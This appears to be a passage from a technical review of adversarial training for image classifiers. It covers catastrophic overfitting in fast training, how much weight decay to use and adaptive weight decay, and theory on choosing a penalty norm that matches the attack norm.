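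One-step training can suffer from both catastrophic and robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues avoided catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 by reducing the FGSM step size from 10/255 to 7/255, but the network's robust error still rose from a best of 53.7% to 59.8% at the end of training.

Pan tracked the collapse by saving an 18-layer network's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training at 8/255. The collapse came between passes 19 and 21 in three runs. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 to 0.00. From then on the FGSM attack did no damage, and the network was effectively training on clean images.

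Pan then interpolated linearly from the still-robust weights averaged over recent training to the collapsed weights. Along this path, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but the network lost about 70% or more of its robust accuracy. Gradient descent responds only to changes in the loss, so it does little to correct a drift in this direction.

The averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44–46% under PGD during the collapse. Each new set of weights had a share of only 0.0005 in the average, so the average moved less than 4% of the way towards the new weights in the 75 batches of the steepest fall. This suggests a repair that takes little computation: replace the weights by their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 8 points. Pan combined this rule with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked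 images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the rule, and none did with it. The networks trained with the rule averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, almost the same as multi-step training with averaged weights, and took about half the computation.

The evidence for the repair is still limited. The repair acted in only one of the four runs, and four runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The result also depended on the threshold: in one run, a threshold of 8 points gave 50.61%, but a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one pass later, after the average had begun to deteriorate, and the network ended at 7.94%. The repair failed for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

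*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights of stable and collapsed networks. The collapsed networks contained outliers, a few weights far larger than the average in their layer. Networks trained with a plain L2 penalty on the weights still lost their robustness late in training. Clipping the outliers helped for a while, but the collapse could return.

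A penalty aimed at the outliers worked better. For a weight $w$ in a layer whose weights have average absolute value $\bar w$, it is approximately

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{|w-\bar w|}{\bar w}-10\Big)\,|w-\bar w|$$

The exponential factor is about 0.0001 for a weight twice the average, so the penalty barely affects it, but 7.4 for a weight 13 times the average. An L2 penalty has no such threshold, so a coefficient large enough to remove the outliers also weakens weights that the network needs. With an L∞ budget of 16/255, twice the usual budget, ordinary one-step training ended with 0% accuracy under ten-step PGD in all three runs. Training with the outlier penalty was stable in all three runs and ended at 36.2%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was only 15.7%, so the penalty prevented the collapse but left the network weak against the stronger attack.

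Zhao and colleagues interpret the outliers as a separate pathway that responds to the FGSM perturbation itself, much as a backdoored network responds to a trigger. Consistent with this, one pass of training on clean images restored a collapsed network, but the collapse tended to recur once one-step adversarial training resumed.

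## How much weight decay adversarial training needs

Rice and colleagues found that an L2 penalty cannot replace early stopping, but almost everyone who trains a network adversarially still uses a little weight decay. Changing the decay coefficient $\lambda$ by a few ten-thousandths can alter robust accuracy by more than many published improvements to adversarial training do, even though each step shrinks the weights very little. Image-classification code usually drops the factor of 2 from the earlier formula, so each step multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With the common values $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, this shrinks the weights by 0.005% per step.

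### Small differences on CIFAR-10

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) began by asking why Rice and colleagues, even without early stopping, had reported much higher robust accuracy for plain PGD training than Mądry and colleagues had. They compared the settings behind 21 published methods on CIFAR-10 and found that four used a weight decay coefficient of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Mądry and colleagues had used 0.0002, and Rice and colleagues 0.0005.

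They then trained 34-layer Wide ResNets on PGD examples with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and varied only the weight decay. For each network, they kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Network | Decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width factor 10 | 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| Width factor 10 | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
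| Width factor 10 | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Width factor 20 | 0.0001 | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
| Width factor 20 | 0.0002 | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
| Width factor 20 | 0.0005 | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

In the narrower network, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy by 7.2 points under PGD and 5.8 points under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points, so someone tuning the decay on clean images would not have noticed this gain in robustness. Doubling the width at a decay of 0.0005 added only 1.1 points under AutoAttack.

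These differences can distort comparisons between methods. The original TRADES code used a decay of 0.0002. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with 0.0005, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 2.3 to 3.8 points, depending on the network and how batch normalisation was handled. With the same decay and narrower network, TRADES reached 53.83% and plain adversarial training 52.19%. TRADES keeps a small lead, but its clean accuracy is about 2 points lower. Two faster forms of adversarial training gained only 1.1 and 1.4 points from the same change. They ran for 15 and 24 passes through the data, which probably left less time for overfitting.

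Networks with less weight decay learned faster at first, but their robust overfitting also began sooner. When Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate before overfitting set in, 0.0005 still gave the most robust network, so a shorter schedule did not make up for a low decay. They also plotted slices of the input space around test images, and the region of correct predictions was larger at 0.0005. Rice and colleagues could not have seen these differences, because their L2 coefficients started at 0.0005 and rose in factors of ten.

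### How the best value moves

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried more closely spaced weight decay values in *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. Each stage of their network mixes four kinds of building block in proportions learned during training. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with PGD and tested it with 20-step PGD, both with a perturbation budget of 0.031.

| Decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
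|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 82.50% | 48.28% |
| 0.0004 | 85.00% | 49.69% |
| 0.0005 | 85.39% | 54.14% |
| 0.0006 | 84.06% | 52.67% |
| 0.0007 | 83.75% | 49.69% |

The peak is probably less sharp than it looks. Du and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 in all their other experiments, and they took every network's checkpoint from one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. A network with a different decay might have been most robust at another point in training. The sweep also used only PGD, so the size of the effect under AutoAttack is unknown. The sweep does show that too much decay can reduce robustness about as much as too little.

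The best weight decay also depends on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. Pang and colleagues used 0.0005 with ReLU, but 0.00005 with ELU, CELU, SELU and tanh, because the larger value made those networks much worse. Even then, these 18-layer networks reached 49.1% to 52.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 53.6% for ReLU.

### A coefficient that follows the gradient

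Another problem with a fixed coefficient is that its strength relative to the loss changes during training. In each step, the loss gradient $g$ moves the weights $w$ by $\eta\|g\|$, and the decay moves them by $\eta\lambda\|w\|$. Suppose $\|w\|=5$ and $\lambda=0.00089$. When $\|g\|=0.5$, the decay step is 0.9% as long as the gradient step. If $\|g\|$ later falls to 0.005, the decay step is 89% as long.

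Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, argue that neither the loss gradient nor the weight decay should dominate, because the weights stay large and the network overfits if the gradient does, and the network cannot fit the data if the decay does. They trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with each of 17 fixed weight decay coefficients between 0.00005 and 0.005. As in Rice and colleagues' experiments, small coefficients led to robust overfitting and large ones to underfitting. The best value, 0.00089, still allowed some overfitting.

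Their remedy is to keep the ratio of the two steps constant by recomputing the coefficient at every step $t$:

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{\text{awd}}\,\frac{\|g_t\|}{\|w_t\|}$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{awd}}$ is the chosen ratio of the decay step's length to the gradient step's length. Take $w=(3,4)$, $g=(0.4,-0.3)$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda_{\text{awd}}=0.022$. The norms of $w$ and $g$ are 5 and 0.5, so $\lambda_t=0.022\times0.5/5=0.0022$. The gradient moves the weights by (−0.04, 0.03) and the decay moves them by (−0.00066, −0.00088), so the new weights are (2.95934, 4.02912). The decay step has length 0.0011, which is 2.2% of the gradient step's length of 0.05. If the gradient were a hundred times smaller, $\lambda_t$ would be a hundred times smaller and the ratio would stay the same. In practice the algorithm smooths $\lambda_t$ slightly by averaging it with earlier values. Computing $\lambda_t$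 adds negligible work because training needs the gradient anyway.

Ghiasi and colleagues tuned both kinds of decay separately on six datasets. They trained with seven-step PGD at 8/255, stopped early using held-out images, and tested with AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Best fixed coefficient | Weight norm, fixed → adaptive | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00089 | 35.58 → 7.11 | 84.31% → 87.08% | 45.19% → 50.03% |
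| CIFAR-100 | 0.0005 | 51.32 → 13.41 | 60.15% → 61.39% | 22.53% → 27.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.00211 | 25.62 → 15.01 | 47.87% → 48.46% | 16.73% → 19.74% |
| SVHN | 0.0000005 | 102.11 → 5.39 | 92.04% → 93.04% | 44.16% → 47.10% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.00089 | 14.39 → 9.05 | 83.96% → 85.42% | 78.73% → 79.24% |
| Flowers | 0.005 | 19.94 → 13.87 | 90.98% → 90.39% | 32.35% → 39.22% |

Adaptive decay raised robust accuracy on every dataset and clean accuracy on all but Flowers. It was also easier to tune. The best fixed coefficient varied by a factor of 10,000 between datasets, while the best adaptive ratio stayed between 0.014 and 0.067.

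The gain from adaptive decay was largest where robust overfitting is worst. On CIFAR-10 it was half a point at a budget of 2/255 and about five points at 8/255. It also grew with longer training. After 50 epochs the best fixed coefficient gave 48.0% and adaptive decay 49.5%, and after 300 epochs they gave 44.5% and 48.8%. Early stopping was already in use, so adaptive decay must do more than replace early stopping.

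Other evidence suggests that adaptive decay discourages memorisation. When Ghiasi and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images random wrong labels and trained without attacks, a network with adaptive decay was about 4 points more accurate than one with fixed decay, although the two did equally well on correct labels. In another run without attacks, adaptive decay left 4.7% of the CIFAR-100 training images unfitted, compared with 1.4% for fixed decay, and test accuracy was the same. Many of the extra unfitted images had wrong or ambiguous labels. These results agree with the memorisation account of robust overfitting.

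However, the fixed-decay baseline was weak. Pang and colleagues reached 52.19% on CIFAR-10 with a fixed coefficient of 0.0005, more than Ghiasi and colleagues reached with adaptive decay. Pang and colleagues used a network with six more layers and trained for 110 epochs with late, sudden cuts in the learning rate, while Ghiasi and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with a gradual decline. Adaptive decay therefore improves results under a schedule prone to overfitting, but this comparison does not show that it beats fixed decay with a well-chosen coefficient and schedule.

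The choice of optimiser matters too. Ghiasi and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-100 with ASAM, a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation that adjusts for the scale of the weights. Robust accuracy was 22.55% with the old fixed weight decay coefficient of 0.0005, 26.38% with the coefficient retuned to 0.00281, and 29.54% with adaptive decay. On CIFAR-10, a 32-layer network trained with ASAM and adaptive decay reached 54.04% robust accuracy.

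### Whether small weights are the cause

These results do not support a simple link between small weights and robustness. On CIFAR-10, the weight norm fell fivefold and robust accuracy rose by almost five points. On SVHN, the norm fell 19-fold but robust accuracy rose by 2.9 points, while on Flowers the norm fell by less than a third and robust accuracy rose by 6.9 points.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt it. Most layers of these networks feed into batch normalisation. Doubling the weights of such a layer doubles both its output and the standard deviation by which batch normalisation divides that output, so the network computes the same function. Shrinking these weights therefore cannot by itself make the network more or less robust. It always lowers the L2 penalty without changing the loss, so the penalised objective has no minimum at any positive weight size. The size of the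 weights at the end of training depends on the course of training, not on a compromise between fit and simplicity.

A measurement by Ghiasi and colleagues on CIFAR-10 illustrates this. They computed the fixed-decay objective (the training loss plus the penalty with $\lambda=0.00089$) for both networks. It was 0.58 for the network trained on that objective and 0.08 for the one trained with adaptive decay. The first network's weight norm of 35.58 gives a penalty of about 0.56, so nearly all of the 0.58 was penalty, and rescaling the weights could have removed much of it.

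Weight decay can still affect training, because the size of the weights determines how far each step turns them. If the loss does not change when $w$ is multiplied by $c$, the gradient at $cw$ is the gradient at $w$ divided by $c$. Doubling the weights therefore halves the gradient, and because the vector is also twice as long, each step turns it only a quarter as far. The effective learning rate is thus $\eta/\|w\|^2$. The gradient is also perpendicular to $w$, as in the worked update, so every gradient step lengthens the weights a little. Without decay, the weights keep growing, which steadily lowers the effective learning rate.

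With decay, the two effects can balance. A gradient step adds about $\eta^2\|g\|^2$ to the squared norm and decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2$. Setting these equal gives the angle by which the weights turn in each step:

$$\frac{\eta\|g\|}{\|w\|}=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

At a learning rate of 0.1, the angle is 0.0045 radians for a decay of 0.0001 and 0.01 radians for 0.0005. Momentum, which most of these experiments used, changes these values but not the reasoning. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the size and rotation of weight vectors settle into such a steady state. Under the adaptive rule, the same calculation gives an angle of $2\lambda_{\text{awd}}$, or 0.044 radians for a ratio of 0.022, compared with 0.013 radians for the best fixed coefficient.

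If weight decay acts through the effective learning rate, raising the learning rate itself should help in a similar way. Pang and colleagues' experiments on batch size partly test this. With a decay of 0.0005 and batches of 512 images, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.4 increased the narrower Wide ResNet's accuracy under PGD from 50.17% to 55.49%, while clean accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Raising the decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 had a similar effect on both accuracies. But with batches of 64, learning rates of 0.05 and 0.1 gave almost the same robust accuracy, so the benefit of a higher rate is limited.

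A result from ordinary training is consistent with this. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that a larger learning rate reduced the gradients of a 50-layer residual network on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, with little effect on validation accuracy.

Another experiment suggests that the effective learning rate is only part of the explanation. The LARS optimiser sets the length of each layer's step as a fraction of the length of its weights, so smaller weights should no longer change direction faster. If the effective learning rate were the main explanation, most of the benefit of adaptive decay should disappear under LARS. Ghiasi and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with and without LARS, and the benefit was almost the same. Adaptive decay raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.20% to 46.87% without LARS and from 43.28% to 46.82% with it. However, they also clipped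 the gradients in the LARS runs, which may have altered the length of some steps, so the test is not decisive.

Weight decay could also work through the final layer, which turns features into class scores and usually has no batch normalisation after it. Smaller weights there make the network less confident, as in logistic regression. Decaying only the final layer would test this, but none of these experiments did so.

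Saether and colleagues studied another effect of weight decay, on the sharpness of the training loss. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds about $2/\eta$. In ordinary training the sharpness tends to rise to this level and then hover there. In their experiments weight decay slowed the rise in every network. In small convolutional networks the sharpness still reached $2/\eta$ but then oscillated less. In a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units, trained with a learning rate of 0.02 and a decay of 0.02, the sharpness levelled off at about 80 instead of 100.

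Saether and colleagues attribute this drop to weight decay constantly pulling the weights towards zero. If sharpness increases with the overall size of the weights, this pull reduces sharpness, and with enough decay the reduction outweighs the tendency of training to increase it. The penalty's own curvature cannot explain the drop, because it would lower the ceiling only from 100 to 99.98.

In a network whose layers all have batch normalisation, halving the weights leaves the function unchanged but quadruples the sharpness, so this mechanism cannot operate there. Saether and colleagues cite earlier work that found decay reduces sharpness in such networks when it is measured after rescaling the weights to a standard length. Their own experiments used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, full-batch gradient descent and no adversarial examples. These experiments are good evidence that decay changes the course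 of training, but they do not show whether this affects robust accuracy. The most direct link between sharpness and robustness is still the earlier finding that flattening the loss surface through adversarial weight perturbation reduces robust overfitting.

### Large datasets, synthetic images and transformers

Robust overfitting weakens when training data are plentiful, so choosing the right amount of decay should matter less. On ImageNet, Ghiasi and colleagues trained a 50-layer residual network against a budget of 4/255 with a fast form of adversarial training. The best fixed coefficient was 0.000005, a hundredth of the usual value on CIFAR-10. It gave 26.71% robust accuracy, compared with 26.84% for the best adaptive ratio. They explain that the network underfits ImageNet, which leaves little overfitting for decay to reduce. They report fixed coefficients only between 0.000004 and 0.000007,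 so their results do not show what happens at 0.0001 or 0.0005.

RobustBench lists each model's accuracy, architecture and use of extra data but not its weight decay, so the strongest current models are hard to compare on weight decay. In the 2026 snapshot that Bunzel analysed, the most robust CIFAR-10 model at a perturbation size of 8/255 was MeanSparse, a 94-layer Wide ResNet with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The 30 ImageNet models at 4/255 averaged 46.69% robust accuracy, and the ten most robust averaged 77.94% clean accuracy.

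A vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them through attention, has come close to the CIFAR-10 robustness record. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They trained with TRADES on a mixture of real and generated images for up to 10,000 epochs, with a weight decay coefficient of 0.5. Their optimiser was Lion, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the sign of its averaged gradient to set the direction.

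The weight decay of 0.5 used with Lion is 1,000 times the usual value for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but the coefficients are not comparable across optimisers. At Lion's learning rate of 0.0001, this decay shrinks the weights by 0.005% per step, the same as the usual SGD setting before momentum. Momentum of 0.9 then makes SGD's decay about ten times stronger than Lion's.

Wu, Song and colleagues also trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet with Lion. Training was unstable at their transformer settings but became stable when they halved the learning rate and doubled the weight decay. This change halves the size of each gradient step but leaves the shrinkage per step the same, so the weights settle at a smaller size. The network then reached 67.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 67.31% with SGD.

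Their results suggest that sensitivity to regularisation falls as data increase. They used the last checkpoint instead of stopping early, which would have lowered robust accuracy in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Rice and colleagues. Raising label smoothing from 0 to 0.4 changed robust accuracy by about half a point, and raising the weight on the TRADES penalty from 2 to 6 changed it by about 0.6 points. The data had a much larger effect. Accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85% with real images only and 73.77% when 90% of the images were synthetic. But Wu, Song and colleagues did not vary the decay on the transformer, and the Wide ResNet's instability shows that a poor combination of decay and learning rate can still make training fail.

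*S2O* (2026) used a different recipe for transformers already pretrained on ImageNet, adversarially training two of them for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette using SGD with a weight decay of 0.0001. That decay had given the least robust Wide ResNets in Pang and colleagues' experiments. SGD had also failed when Wu, Song and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch, reaching only 75.06% clean accuracy. The best decay for a transformer therefore probably depends on its starting weights and optimiser as much as on its architecture, and a coefficient copied from a Wide ResNet recipe is not a safe default.

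## Gaussian data and the choice of which norm to penalise

The CIFAR-10 experiments on weight decay varied the strength of an L2 penalty but did not try other norms. In a linear model, the attack already acts somewhat like a penalty on the dual norm of the weights, so a further penalty might add nothing. It is also not obvious which norm that penalty should use. Vilucchio and colleagues studied this choice in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

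### The teacher model

Each input is a list of $d$ independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance 1. A hidden list of weights $w_\star$, the teacher, gives each input the label $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of $w_\star^\top x$, possibly with some noise. A linear classifier sees $n$ labelled examples and minimises the adversarial logistic loss plus a penalty:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\log\!\Big(1+e^{-y_i w^\top(x_i+\delta_i)/\sqrt d}\Big)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^d|w_j|^r$$

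The exponent $r$ determines the norm. Setting $r=1$ gives an L1 penalty, and $r=2$ gives the squared L2 penalty used in weight decay.

Vilucchio and colleagues let $n$ and $d$ grow together while the ratio $\alpha=n/d$ stays fixed. In this limit the test errors no longer depend on which examples are in the training set. An L∞ budget has to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, or the attacker could overwhelm any classifier with evenly spread weights. Below, $\varepsilon$ is therefore the budget per input value times $\sqrt d$. With $d=1{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.2$ lets the attacker change each value by 0.0063.

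Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2025) had already solved a model of this type in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, but only for L2 penalties. The newer theory covers any convex penalty that is a sum over the weights.

### Three numbers that determine the errors

In the limit, the errors of the trained classifier $\hat w$ depend on only three numbers:

- The overlap with the teacher, $m=w_\star^\top\hat w/d$.
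- The squared length, $q=\|\hat w\|_2^2/d$.
- The size of the weights in the dual norm, $P$. For an L∞ attack, this is the average absolute weight, $\|\hat w\|_1/d$.

If $\rho$ is the teacher's average squared weight and $\tau$ the amount of label noise, the clean error is

$$\frac1\pi\arccos\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{(\rho+\tau^2)\,q}}\right)$$

Without noise, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between $\hat w$ and $w_\star$. The two classifiers disagree only on inputs between their decision boundaries, so the clean error is this angle divided by 180°. A cosine of 0.9 means an angle of 26° and a clean error of 14%.

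The boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but the attacker can flip, also depends on $P$. An L∞ attack can move the score by up to $\varepsilon P$, and the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt q$, so the attacker can change the sign of any score within $\varepsilon P/\sqrt q$ standard deviations of zero. The ratio $P/\sqrt q$ is 1 if all the weights have the same size, and 0.1 if only 1% of them are nonzero and those are equal in size. At $\varepsilon=0.2$ the attacker can change the sign of 15.9% of scores in the first case and 1.6% in the second.

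The robust error is the fraction of inputs close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to push them across it, plus the fraction that lie farther away and are misclassified. A penalty can therefore lower the robust error by aligning the classifier more closely with the teacher or by reducing $P/\sqrt q$.

Vilucchio and colleagues found the three numbers using Gordon's min-max theorem, which let them replace the large random matrix of training data with two random vectors. This leaves a small set of equations that a computer can solve by iteration. Simulations with 1,000 inputs agreed with the solutions.

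### Matching the penalty to the attack

Vilucchio and colleagues compared L1, L2 and L3 penalties, each at its best strength, under L∞ attacks with $\varepsilon=0.2$. When examples were scarce, the L1 penalty gave the lowest robust error. Its advantage came from the boundary error, which only under L1 went to zero as the number of examples went to zero.

Their fitted curves for $\varepsilon=0.3$ and a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.001 explain this. Under the L1 penalty, $P/\sqrt q$ shrank roughly as $\sqrt\alpha$, so a hundredfold cut in data reduced the attacker's reach about tenfold. Under the L2 and L3 penalties, the ratio stayed constant. But the cosine with the teacher fell faster under L1, roughly as $\alpha^{0.9}$, compared with $\alpha^{0.5}$ for the other two. With very few examples, then, the L1 classifier is close to guessing, and its advantage is mainly that an attack cannot make it much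 less accurate.

The results are more useful at moderate amounts of data. Vilucchio and colleagues compared the robust error of L2 and L1 penalties for budgets up to 0.5 and $\alpha$ between about 0.1 and 1. The difference ranged from roughly 4 points in favour of L2 to roughly 10 points in favour of L1, with L1 doing better when the budget was large and data were scarce.

With as many examples as input dimensions ($\alpha=1$), the best exponent for the penalty norm moved smoothly from 2 (L2) at tiny attack budgets to 1 (L1) at large ones. L2 is the natural choice without an attack because these Gaussian data favour no direction. If the teacher had only a few nonzero weights, L1 would presumably be better even without an attack.

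The L1 penalty is best only because L1 is dual to L∞. As the attack budget grew, the best exponent for the penalty approached 2 under L2 attacks and 3 under L3/2 attacks, for which the dual norm is L3.

The same rule applies when some inputs are easier to alter than others. In one experiment, the attack norm counted changes to half of the inputs 2.5 times as heavily as changes to the other half, which made the other half easier to alter. The dual norm penalises the model's weights on the easily altered inputs 2.5 times as much as the rest. This penalty gave a lower robust error than a plain L2 penalty at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the gap grew with the budget.

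### Rademacher complexity and the number of inputs

Learning theory supports the matching rule without assuming Gaussian data. The Rademacher complexity of a class of models measures how well the class can match random labels. A class that matches them well can also fit chance patterns in the training set, so its error on new data may be much higher than its training error.

An L∞ attack makes random labels easier to match. It lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so when one random sign is more common than the other, choosing a large or small $\|w\|_1$ improves the match. Among $n$ random signs, one typically outnumbers the other by about $\sqrt n$, which adds a term of about $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$ times the largest $\|w\|_1$ in the class.

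*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) proved that this term is unavoidable. If the weights have an $\ell_r$ norm of at most $W$, the attack adds at most $\varepsilon W d^{\,1-1/r}/\sqrt n$ to the complexity, and the total is at least a constant fraction of that. The factor $d^{\,1-1/r}$ is 1 for an L1 limit and $\sqrt d$ for an L2 limit.

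Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to attacks in any $\ell_p$ norm. The factor is then at most $\max(d^{\,1-1/r-1/p},1)$. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this gives:

| Norm limiting the attack | Weights limited in L1 | Weights limited in L2 | Weights limited in L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1 | 55 | 211 |
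| L2 | 1 | 1 | 3.8 |
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An L1 limit of 1 allows fewer classifiers than an L2 limit of 1, though it looks safe against every attack in the table. If the best classifier spreads its weight evenly over all 3,072 inputs, its L1 norm is 55 times its L2 norm. The L1 limit would have to be 55 times looser to include it, which cancels the advantage. The matching penalty therefore helps most when some good classifier has a small dual norm.

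Yin and colleagues found a similar dependence on dimension in ReLU networks. When they limited only the product of the layers' spectral norms, the adversarial complexity was at least of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$, whereas a known bound for ordinary training grows only logarithmically with $d$. For networks with one hidden layer, they removed the explicit dependence on $d$ by limiting the sum of the absolute weights in the first layer. That result applies to a computable upper bound on the adversarial loss, not to the loss itself.

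In experiments on MNIST, the gap between robust training error and robust test error grew with the input dimension. An L1 penalty reduced the gap, though a smaller gap does not necessarily mean a lower test error.

### A perfect fit can be fragile without label noise

Comparing norms doesn't show whether any penalty is better than none. Several theoretical results had suggested that explicit penalties become unnecessary for ordinary accuracy when a model has far more weights than examples. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, showed that a penalty can still improve robust accuracy in such models.

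They began with ridge regression on Gaussian inputs and exact targets $y=\theta_\star^\top x$, where $\theta_\star$ has length 1. Training involved no attack. At test time an L2 attacker could move the input in any direction that left the true answer unchanged, that is, perpendicular to $\theta_\star$. Let $a$ be the model's error along $\theta_\star$ and $b$ the length of its weights in all other directions. The clean error is $a^2+b^2$, and the robust error is

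$$a^2+(1+\varepsilon^2)\,b^2+\varepsilon\sqrt{8/\pi}\;b\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$$

The attacker can exploit only $b$, so the robust error penalises $b$ more heavily than $a$. A ridge penalty shrinks all the weights, which increases $a$ but reduces $b$ faster. With four times as many inputs as examples and $\varepsilon=0.4$, their formulas give:

| Ridge strength | $a^2$ | $b^2$ | Clean error | Robust error |
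|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 (perfect fit) | 0.563 | 0.188 | 0.750 | 1.019 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.058 | 0.808 | 0.955 |

Under attack, the perfect fit does worse than a model that always predicts zero, whose error is 1. The penalty raises the clean error and lowers the robust error, even though the targets contain no noise for it to average out. The best penalty strength grows with the ratio of inputs to examples.

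Donhauser and colleagues then studied classification with adversarial training. They trained logistic regression on L∞ attacks with a squared L2 penalty, using data in which only the first input feature determined the label. With 1,000 examples, 8,000 features and an attack budget of 0.1, reducing the penalty well past the point where the model classified every training example correctly under attack substantially increased both clean and robust test error. Stopping training early lowered both errors, as a larger penalty did.

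An L∞ attack of size 0.1 can push about 8% of the training inputs across the true boundary, which amounts to label noise. The overfitting remained when the experiment was repeated with attacks that never cross the boundary, which rules this out as the cause. Hard or mislabelled images may cause robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, but a linear model can overfit without them.

The proposed explanation combines the L2 penalty with the L1 penalty implicit in the attack. A strong L2 penalty keeps the scores small, so the L1 penalty remains effective and the classifier concentrates its weight on few input coordinates. Without the L2 penalty, the weights grow and training comes to maximise the smallest margin. In high dimensions the training examples are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the classifier must spread its weight over many coordinates to give each example a large margin. In simulations,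 the ratio of the L1 to the L2 norm of the weights closely followed the robust error, which supports this account. An L2 penalty can therefore help against L∞ attacks even though the matching norm is L1.

In one experiment, flipping some training labels surprisingly made the unpenalised classifier more robust, because it could no longer fit all its examples. A well-chosen L2 penalty was still better. Donhauser and colleagues also trained shallow neural networks to tell 1s from 3s on MNIST after removing doubtful images, and early stopping improved robust accuracy there too.

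Their theorems cover only the perfect fits that gradient descent finds. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out that earlier theory had not ruled out other, more robust perfect fits, and studies the question for regression in general.

### The best penalty when the true model is known

Even with unlimited data, the most robust linear model may not be the true one. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, studied this case for Gaussian inputs with any covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and attacks in any norm. If $E(w)$ is the clean squared error, the robust error is

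$$E(w)+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2+2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\,\|w\|_*\sqrt{E(w)}$$

This is the earlier worst-case squared loss, $(|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*)^2$, averaged over Gaussian residuals. The true weights $w_0$ minimise the clean error, and setting all the weights to zero minimises the dual norm. Dohmatob and Scetbon proved that a compromise between them is optimal up to a constant factor:

$$\min_w\;(w-w_0)^\top\Sigma\,(w-w_0)+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$$

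The penalty is the squared dual norm, weighted by the squared attack budget. For an L2 attack this is ridge regression. Accepting a higher clean error than that of this solution improves robustness by at most a constant factor.

The constant factor can matter in practice. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated, there is no noise, $w_0$ has length 1 and the L2 budget is 0.5. The rule shrinks the weights to $0.8w_0$, which has a robust error of 0.33, while $w_0$ has a robust error of 0.25. The theorem gives the right kind of penalty and the order of magnitude of the robust error, but the penalty strength still needs tuning.

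### From the model to images and deep networks

The exact results assume Gaussian inputs, labels that depend on a linear score, and a linear classifier that cannot learn new features. Researchers have shown for many learning problems that Gaussian formulas also predict the errors on non-Gaussian data, but Vilucchio and colleagues did not prove this for adversarial training.

The published 2026 version of their paper includes a test on real images, in which a linear classifier learned to tell MNIST 0s from 1s under L∞ adversarial training. The L1 penalty gave the lowest errors, as the theory predicts. The test is weak evidence because all the errors were around 1% or less on 1,000 test images, so the results for the different penalties differed by only a few images. The penalty strength was also fixed at 0.001 for every norm rather than tuned for each. The stated attack budgets were 1 and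 2, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. If they follow the rescaling used in the theory, as the low errors suggest, the attacker could change each pixel by only 0.036 or 0.071, well below the usual MNIST budget of 0.3.

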